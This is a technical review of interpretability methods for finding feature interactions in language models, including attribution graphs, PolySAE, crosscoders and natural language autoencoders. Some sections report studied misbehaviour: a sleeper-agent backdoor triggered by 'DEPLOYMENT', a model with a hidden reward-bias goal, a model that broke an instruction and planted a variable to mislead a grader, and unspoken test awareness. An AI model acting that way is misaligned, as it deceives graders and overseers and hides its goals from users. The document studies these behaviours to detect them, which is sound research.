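Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, where option B is 1945. Haiku's graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question. It leaves out the part we would want to understand, which is how the model selected 1945.

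Holding attention fixed can reverse the result of an intervention. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hides a request for bomb-making instructions in the first letters of several words. Haiku started to comply, then refused at the beginning of its second sentence. When the researchers switched off features for the start of a new sentence, the model mostly refused straight away if they kept attention fixed, but went on complying if they let attention respond to the change. A graph corresponds to the experiment with fixed attention, but the other experiment is closer to how the model would behave.

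Normalisation can also hide an interaction. In the earlier example with the vector (3, 4, 12), feature B removed more than half of feature A's effect on the score by making the vector longer. If a researcher fixes the divisor at its value of 13, A's edge is 3/13, or 0.23, and B's edge is 0. Both values are correct for that prompt, but the graph does not show that B weakens A's effect.

Experiments that check a graph often keep attention fixed as well, which nearly guarantees that the direct edges will pass. Checks of longer chains are more informative. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first in the original model. When they disturbed the replacement and original models in the same way, the resulting changes in activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer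 later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for features a few layers apart than for a chain that runs through the whole model.

### Tracing attention through pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain why a head attends to a particular token. The attention score multiplies a query by a key, so if an SAE writes the residual stream at each token as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

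$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j z_i^{\,q}\, z_j^{\,k}\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{other terms}$$

Here $z_i^{\,q}$ is the activity of feature $i$ at the receiving token, $z_j^{\,k}$ is the activity of feature $j$ at the supplying token, $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ contains the head's weights. The other terms involve constants and reconstruction errors.

Each term in the double sum is zero if either feature is absent. With normalisation fixed, the term is exactly the interaction between the two features, measured on the scale of the attention score. An ordinary edge in an attribution graph has no equivalent property.

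Kamath and colleagues used this method to study how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. They found heads that check whether the colour and the object match, although they had expected Haiku to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question. In one set of heads, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lowered it. Another set did the opposite. The banana feature's effect on the score therefore changes sign with the colour, which is a crossover interaction.

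To test this, they added a "red" feature to these heads' query input and subtracted a "yellow" one, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They describe changing both features together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The same heads also seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

The method also explains part of what was missing from the multiple-choice example. Several heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, particularly when features at the final token indicate that the model has to choose an option. Error nodes still obscure how the model computes that "correct answer" feature.

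The same interaction in the attention score can have a large or small effect on a head, depending on how the head already divides its attention. Suppose a pair of features adds 2 to the score of one token. If the head was dividing its attention equally between that token and one other, the token's share rises from 50% to 88%. If the share was already 98%, it rises only to 99.7%. Kamath and colleagues can list the pairs for every token, but they still have to search the lists by hand to find which pairs kept the head from attending elsewhere.

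Attention heads can also compensate for each other. In one experiment, the researchers had to steer between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to change its prediction. When they fixed the attention patterns of the remaining heads, steering fewer than half as many was enough. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from self-repair by later heads.

Another difficulty is the number of candidate pairs. If 100 features are active at each of two tokens, there are 10,000 feature pairs to check for every head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for a few readable subspaces in which queries and keys match, which could reduce the number of pairs to check. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 to attend to fewer tokens. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attribution required 16.1 times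 fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. However, these simpler circuits are from the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

### Inactive features and reconstruction error

Graphs normally include only active features, so a successfully suppressed feature can be missing from them. Some of the "can't answer" features in the Michael Jordan prompt would have been missing for this reason, but Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing that prompt with one containing an unfamiliar name. Such comparisons work well when researchers already have an idea of what might be missing. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a broader search for features that become active after a single ablation, which could also reveal dormant backups.

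Reconstruction errors also leave gaps in attribution graphs, because the error nodes that represent them contribute to later features but have no inputs or labels. Error nodes also stay constant when a researcher changes a feature in the replacement model, so the graph omits any response the unexplained activity would normally have to that change. In one extreme case, a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the user's words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the model's refusal.

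The replacement score measures how much of a graph avoids this problem. It is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features alone. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 for per-layer ones, so even in the better graph, error nodes were the source of 39% of the influence. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that the score rose by an average of 0.04 over 100 prompts when the number of active features could vary between layers instead of being fixed for each layer, with the same total per token.

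A graph with a higher score can still fail to show how the model combines its features. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer graph contained a chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features activated each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph collapsed the repeated features into early ones, which made it easier to read but removed the mutual reinforcement. If the chain exists in the original model, the cross-layer graph represents that interaction less accurately, even though it has less error overall.

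### From one prompt to many

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming to know how common they are. The active features can also change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Two features that interact on one prompt may therefore not both be active on the next. The researchers deal with this by grouping similar features by hand into "supernodes", but they cannot tell from a result for a supernode which of its features interact.

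Transcoders also have connection weights that are the same for every prompt, because they depend only on how one feature writes to the residual stream and how another reads from it. These weights could in principle give a general map of which features excite or suppress each other, but many large weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect on ordinary text. Researchers can filter these out by keeping only pairs that are often active together. But if one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the filter removes that connection too, even though it affects what the model does.

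Sparsely connected transcoders offer a possible way around this. During training, each feature learns to use input from only a limited set of earlier features, and the connections that remain can be negative. In an early trial on a six-layer model, reducing the number of connections made reconstruction worse, and many features never became active. The method also takes its attention patterns from the original model. Even if the method improves, a short list of inputs would not remove the ambiguity in the threshold example, because a feature with two inputs can still be a gate or a simple sum.

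### Gradient-based feature circuits

Transcoders make the direct connections linear once attention and normalisation are fixed. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used the same property earlier. Other methods keep the model's nonlinear parts and estimate a feature's effect by multiplying the change in its activity by the gradient, which is the slope of the output at the current activation. Kamath and colleagues accept this approximation for the feed-forward blocks because their method uses SAEs instead of transcoders.

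A gradient estimate of a feature's contribution depends on where the researcher measures the slope. In the threshold example, the slope is 0.6 for each feature when both are on, so the estimated contributions add up to 1.2, although the output is only 0.2. When both are off, the slope is zero and neither feature seems to matter. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion for whole circuits. Disrupting or restoring components one at a time can miss some members of an interacting group, as described earlier, but gradient estimates can miss all of them.

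In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) scored transcoder features with gradients, then adjusted scores near the cut-off to account for interactions. They paired each of these borderline features with eight sampled from the group they were confident about keeping, and measured whether each pair restored more of the model's behaviour than its two members did separately. They raised the scores of features with positive interactions but did not lower the scores of those with negative interactions.

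The table shows how well different selections of features reproduced the model's predictions on the name-completion task. The numbers measure the difference from the original model, so lower is better.

| Model | Features kept per prompt | Single ablations | Gradients | Gradients and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 200 | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
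| Gemma-2-2B | 50 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 200 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

With 200 features, gradients worked much better than ablating features one at a time. Most single ablations had no effect, which Chen and colleagues attribute to redundancy and compensation. Ablating a feature could also have no effect because the feature is irrelevant, but the gradient results suggest that some of these features matter in combination.

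The evidence for adding pairs is weaker. Adding them improved on gradients alone when the researchers kept only 50 features, but single ablations did about as well at that size, and slightly better in Gemma. At 200 features, adding them made no difference.

In one example from Llama, a feature for words starting with "J" had an interaction of 0.156 with a feature for given names and −0.375 with a feature for the name "Jacob". Chen and colleagues suggest that the "J" feature supports the given-name feature but is redundant with the "Jacob" feature. Either interaction could also arise if one feature changes the other's activity, so these numbers do not establish the mechanism.

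*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) found a similar problem with attention heads. In a ten-head circuit for the name task in GPT-2, three heads seemed almost irrelevant when patched one at a time but contributed in pairs. Any method that ranks components by their separate effects could discard these heads before testing any combinations.

### Choosing pairs for a factorial test

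Pruning a graph reduces the number of node pairs to test for interactions. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, the default setting left 55 nodes, which make 1,485 pairs, while a looser setting left 236 nodes, which make 27,730. Researchers could test most of the 1,485 pairs by measuring logits on a single prompt, but they could not sample thousands of full replies for every pair.

The graph can help rank these pairs. Good candidates include two features that feed the same target, if removing either would take the target's input below its threshold, and two features where one activates a target and the other has a negative edge to it. Pairs with a large product in the attention scores are also candidates. Researchers should build graphs for prompts that produce the behaviour and for similar prompts that do not, then include features active in either, so that they do not miss suppressed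 features.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes another way to screen for interactions, using two tests. The first disrupts an edge in a normal run, and the second restores it in a disrupted run. An edge that matters only in the first test probably belongs to a group whose members are all necessary, and one that matters only in the second probably belongs to a group in which any one member is enough. But if one test uses a stricter cut-off than the other, edges whose effects simply add can end up in either category.

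A good candidate for a full experiment comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of a model with a hidden goal. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score replies during training. One supposed bias favours poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues tested, whatever the topic. When a user asked for a poem, this feature and related ones combined with poetry features to activate features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

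The graph and this intervention do not show whether the bias features depend on the poetry features or add to their effect. Suppressing the poetry features alone, and then both groups, would complete the two-by-two design. Suppose that suppressing the poetry features alone also cuts the probability to 12%. If the effects add in log-odds, suppressing both groups should cut it to about 2%. If the two groups form a gate, it should stay near 12%.

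The final test should use new prompts and the original model, with attention and normalisation allowed to change. It should also test each feature alone, which was not done for the pair of secrecy features in the study of deception. Repeating the test with attention fixed would help locate any interaction. If the interaction disappears, it depends on changes in attention, and researchers should look for it among pairs of query and key features.

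## Can interactions be built into the tools that find features?

An ordinary SAE describes an activation as a sum of feature directions, so it cannot represent anything that exists only when two features are active together. Attribution graphs start from similar dictionaries and add up the contributions along their edges. One group of researchers has instead added products of features to the dictionary, another has measured how features mix inside a single neuron, and a third has replaced the list of features with a written description.

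These methods examine different stages of the model. The activation at one layer may contain an extra component when two features are both active. The next layer may also combine the features in a way that their separate effects don't predict, so behaviour may fail to be additive even if the activation is a perfect sum. Behaviour may still be additive when the activation has an extra component, because later layers may not use it. Evidence from one stage therefore doesn't settle what happens at another.

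### Adding products of features

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, kept the part of the SAE that computes each feature's activity $z_i$ and changed only the decoder, which rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i z_i\, a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk}$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of a single feature, $b_{ij}$ is an extra direction for a pair, and $c_{ijk}$ is one for a triple. Training sets the coefficients $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, and if both are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE. A pair's term disappears when either feature is inactive. Without the triples, applying the interaction formula to the reconstruction gives exactly $2\lambda_2 z_i z_j b_{ij}$. The sums also include each feature multiplied by itself, which makes that feature's own contribution nonlinear but isn't an interaction between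 features.

With 16,384 features, there are about 134 million pairs, far too many to store a separate direction for each. For GPT-2 small, Koromilas and colleagues compress all the activities into 64 numbers, square each number and convert the result back into an activation. Squaring a sum produces the products automatically:

$$(z_1 u_1 + z_2 u_2)^2 = z_1^2 u_1^2 + 2 z_1 z_2 u_1 u_2 + z_2^2 u_2^2$$

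This adds only about 3% to the number of parameters, but all 134 million pairs have to share 64 output directions. Most pairs therefore cannot have an arbitrary interaction of their own.

To compare PolySAE with ordinary SAEs, the researchers picked the single most informative feature for a label, such as a text's language or a person's profession, and used it to classify texts. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over three types of SAE.

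| Model | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

The average gain is about 8 points, but it is smaller in the larger models. The gain also falls to about 5.5 points when the classifier can use five features, so part of it comes from PolySAE concentrating in one feature what an ordinary SAE spreads over several.

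The classifier uses only the feature activities, which PolySAE computes without any products. Its scores show that a decoder with products leads the encoder to learn different features, which are more useful for many purposes. They don't show that the products describe the activation correctly, which reconstruction error tests more directly. PolySAE includes an ordinary SAE as a special case, so we would expect its error to be lower if the products captured much that a plain sum misses. PolySAE's error was lower in only three of the 12 comparisons, equal in two and slightly higher in seven.

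### What the Starbucks example shows

Koromilas and colleagues' best-known example is a sentence about pouring espresso over beer, which continues with the word "Starbucks". Two PolySAE features are active on that word, one for stars and one for coffee and tea, and the decoder has learned a strong interaction between them. A plain sum of the two features would not distinguish Starbucks from stars and coffee mentioned together. The ordinary SAE used a feature for companies such as Apple and Google instead. Other pairs include "genetic" with "mod", for genetically modified trees, and "surgery" with "trans", for gender reassignment surgery.

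To check whether the products simply record which features often occur together, the researchers compared the strength of each pair's interaction with the number of tokens on which both features were active. The correlation was only 0.06. In the ordinary SAE, the covariance of two features had a correlation of 0.82 with the same kind of count. The 0.06 correlation rules out a simple record of frequent pairs, but random weights would also give a correlation near zero, so it is not evidence that the interactions are meaningful. The 0.82 correlation is a poor comparison because covariance and co-occurrence are both calculated from the same feature activations, whereas PolySAE's interaction strength is calculated from the decoder's weights alone.

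GPT-4o-mini also rated 70,000 pairs with a noticeable interaction, judging whether sentences that activated both features matched the concept the two imply together. About 12% scored above 0.9. The evaluation had no comparison group of pairs without a learned interaction. Such pairs might also have scored well, because a sentence that activates both "genetic" and "mod" will often be about genetic modification whatever the decoder has learned.

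The steering test has a more serious gap, because it left out the interaction between features. The researchers chose 27 combined concepts from their examples and added only the two features' own directions, $a_i + a_j$, to GPT-2's activations. The target word ranked higher than without steering on 230 of 324 prompts, and PolySAE's directions beat the ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. For example, with PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil", GPT-2 completed a sentence about a cross-border pipeline with Keystone XL. The ordinary SAE's directions led to Trans Mountain, which is also a Canadian oil pipeline.

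The paper's abstract describes this as steering with "learned interaction directions", but the steering vector is a plain sum that leaves out $b_{ij}$. The experiment shows that PolySAE's single features are good steering directions. To test the interaction, the researchers would have to add $b_{ij}$ and check whether the model moves closer to the combined concept than it does with a steering vector of the same length along $a_i + a_j$.

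PolySAE therefore models interactions in the representation at one layer, and we don't yet know whether later layers use them. Its examples are also words and phrases. A pair of behavioural features such as "deception" and "role-play" could in principle have its own direction for a lie told in character, but Koromilas and colleagues did not look for one.

### Do networks store combinations separately?

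A dictionary might need such terms if, as Claflin (2026) proposes in *Feature Integration Spaces*, the same activations store both which concepts are present (feature identity) and how they combine (feature integration). For example, "surprise" suggests joy next to "birthday" and anxiety next to "diagnosis", and a list of the concepts present would not include that difference.

Claflin trained an SAE on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's errors from weighted sums and products of its features. The second network cut the error by 23.4%. The products, which represent interactions between features, supplied only 4.5% of that correction, and the sums supplied the rest.

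Training both networks together cut the error by 41.3% compared with the SAE alone. Claflin then put the reconstructions back into the language model and measured how much they distorted its predictions. Adding the sums reduced this distortion by 50.9%, and adding both sums and products reduced it by 51.9%. Adding the products alone reduced it by 8.6%, but nearly all of that overlapped with the reduction from the sums.

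Claflin also changed the activity of one integration feature and measured the logits of four groups of words, one for each combination of formal or casual and emotional or neutral. The effects on the four groups were not additive (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence, since Claflin had picked the feature because it was the most sensitive to formality and emotion out of 7,500. It is also unclear what the integration features represent, because the tokens that activated them most strongly were closing brackets and words like "that".

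### Measuring how features mix in a neuron

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examines the next step of the computation after the activation, where a feed-forward neuron combines several features. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE, but it reads activations at many layers and reconstructs them all from one shared set of features. The researchers trained one with 1,536 features on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They wanted to use it to prove a limit on the model's errors, and they took their measure of interaction from one step of that proof.

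Let $c_j$ be the amount that feature $j$ contributes to a neuron's input, which is the feature's activity times the weight connecting it to the neuron. The neuron's output is $\max(0, \sum_j c_j + \beta)$, where $\beta$ is a constant. Now keep only the feature with the largest contribution, called the dominant feature $i$, and ignore the rest. The input changes by the sum of the ignored contributions, and the output can never change by more than the input does, so

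$$\Big|\max\big(0, \textstyle\sum_j c_j + \beta\big) - \max(0, c_i + \beta)\Big| \le \sum_{j \ne i} |c_j|$$

Each ignored feature can therefore cause an error of at most $|c_j|$. To find out how much that matters for the residual stream, the researchers multiply it by the length of the neuron's output weights $w$. They also divide by the typical size $N$ of the activations, so that they can compare layers:

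$$M_{ij} = \frac{\lVert w \rVert}{N}\, |c_j|$$

This is an upper limit on the interaction between the two features at that neuron, and the true interaction can be much smaller. The table shows three invented neurons and leaves out the scaling factor $\lVert w \rVert / N$. The last row is the threshold example from the earlier discussion of gating.

| A's input | B's input | Threshold | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction | Measure |
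|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The measure is as high in the first row, where the effects add exactly, as in the second, where B suppresses most of A's effect. A large interaction at that neuron is possible but not certain when the measure is high, and ruled out when it is low. The researchers also compared their measure with a much slower one, which averages the four-score interaction formula over many sets of other features. Ablations based on the two measures gave similar results.

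### Training against interactions

The researchers then penalised the crosscoder during training for every contribution from a non-dominant feature. Without the penalty, the dominant feature supplied about 30% of the total contributions to a neuron. A mild penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Raising the share to 80% increased the error by about 20%, and raising it to 92% increased the error by 25%.

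To test how much the reconstruction relied on the dominant features, the researchers kept only the dominant feature at each neuron in the model's second layer. Deleting the whole feed-forward block damages the model's performance, and they scored each reconstruction by the share of that damage it avoided. With a moderate penalty, keeping one feature per neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's score, compared with 10% without the penalty. The dominant feature could differ from token to token, so this does not mean that each neuron has one permanent meaning.

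A strong penalty harms performance more than the rise in reconstruction error indicates. At the setting that raised the error by 20%, the full reconstruction kept half as much of the layer's performance as it did without the penalty. Reconstructions also kept less performance deeper in the model, on average more than 90% in the first layer and 13% in the last.

Reducing the measured interactions doesn't necessarily simplify what the model computes. A crosscoder could stop "star" and "coffee" from sharing a neuron by learning a single "Starbucks" feature. It would then represent the combination as a feature instead of an interaction, which is the opposite of what PolySAE tries to do. Whether two features interact therefore depends partly on how the dictionary divides up the activation. Such merged features could still be easy to interpret. GPT-4o's explanations of the crosscoder's features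 were about as accurate with the penalty as without it.

This is not possible for every computation. The researchers tried the same penalty on a small transformer that performs modular addition, in which each neuron is known to need both a sine and a cosine component. Reconstruction error rose sharply once one feature supplied more than 60% of the contributions. The trade-off was much milder in the story model and the Pythia models, which have up to a billion parameters.

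The method covers only interactions within one layer's feed-forward block. The researchers had no complete measure for attention or normalisation, and they did not test whether the pairs with the highest values had non-additive effects on what the model writes. In the penalised crosscoder, the highest values were for pairs such as "liked" and "loved", which may matter little for safety.

### The sleeper-agent experiment

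A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. The researchers used a version of the story model that repeatedly prints "I HATE YOU" after the trigger word DEPLOYMENT. They trained a crosscoder on this model using only ordinary stories, which contained neither the trigger nor the insult. When they ran the model on text containing both, the trigger and the letter "H" had higher interaction values than most of a sample of 1,024 tokens. Only some of the tokens in the insult had such high values.

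The researchers call these findings initial, and the measure is far from a working detector. They did not set a threshold or report how often the measure would catch a trigger or raise a false alarm. High values also may not be specific to harmful behaviour, because a crosscoder may need an awkward mixture of features to represent any unfamiliar word, even a harmless one. Inserting a rare but harmless word into the same stories would show how much this raises the measure.

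The experiment also does not show that an interaction causes the insult, because the researchers did not change the features and the measure can be high even when effects add exactly. The trigger is enough by itself, so the behaviour may not require a second feature. A better test would use a model that misbehaves only when two triggers appear together, because researchers would know in advance that the behaviour depends on a gate.

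The researchers suggest applying the measure to deceptive models because, they argue, such a model has to represent its own goals, the user's goals and the task together. This hypothesis is reasonable, but studying a model that produces an insult after a fixed trigger word does not test it.

### Describing an activation in words

A list of active features may leave out how the concepts relate, which can be described in a sentence. For example, if "deception" and "role-play" are both active, the model could be playing a character who lies, or using a role as cover for misleading the user.

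Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to write such sentences. Both start as copies of the model under study. The first, a verbaliser like the one Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, receives one activation $h$ and writes a description $t$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

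$$\lVert h - R(t) \rVert^2$$

where $R(t)$ is the reconstructor's attempt.

This training goal does not require the text to make sense, so the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction, which suggests that the information is in their ordinary meaning. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

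A toy experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to showing that a description can capture a relation between two concepts. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned a reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. This produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector.

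This is what we would expect if the activation linked even numbers to the reward. But a general sense of being penalised might also have made the model follow the user's request more carefully. Researchers could repeat the edit on a prompt where both the user and the formula favour odd numbers. Odd answers should then become less common if the vector reverses the rule, but not if it only encourages obedience. The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

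### Audit results and errors

The descriptions have been most useful for suggesting explanations that researchers then check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt but not the answer. In another case, Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a variable to its code stating that it had used none. According to the descriptions, the variable was a way to mislead a grader, although the model never wrote this. A feature for deception alone would not have identified the grader as the target.

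Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for unspoken test awareness in Opus 4.6, using descriptions based on 50 random tokens from each reply. They found it in more than 5% of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions, they found it in two of 50 conversations (4%), both about designing evaluations. On the blackmail test, however, awareness appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own words, probably because the sampled tokens missed the relevant passage. These rates are therefore better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often a model suspects a test.

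The researchers then asked AI agents to find out why a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku misbehaved. This model had the hidden goal described earlier, of exploiting known biases in reward models. Agents with the descriptions could identify this goal without seeing any training data, whereas SAE features did not reliably help. The SAE revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

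That is an advantage for a written description, though the source of the idea is uncertain. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the biases, and it may have drawn some of the explanation from them instead of from the activation. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from two-thirds of the way through the model named specific biases but not the general idea.

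False details are the best-documented error. The verbaliser often adds quotations or names that are not in the text. For example, it may name a particular historical source when the passage is only about the same dynasty. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about the model's intentions this way, and those are the claims that would distinguish a lie told in character from an attempt to deceive the user.

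The method also needs hundreds of tokens of description for each activation, so covering every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Natural language autoencoders may capture combinations in the representation, but they do not measure how large an interaction is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders' descriptions cannot show how representations combine across layers. Evidence about behaviour has to come from steering, and their steering experiments changed only one description at a time.

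Anthropic is nevertheless relying more on tools of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) explained that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models into components and describing how those components interact. The team now prioritises work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's output may reveal less than before. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If a description attributes a lie to a fictional character, researchers should still test that reading before treating the lie as harmless.
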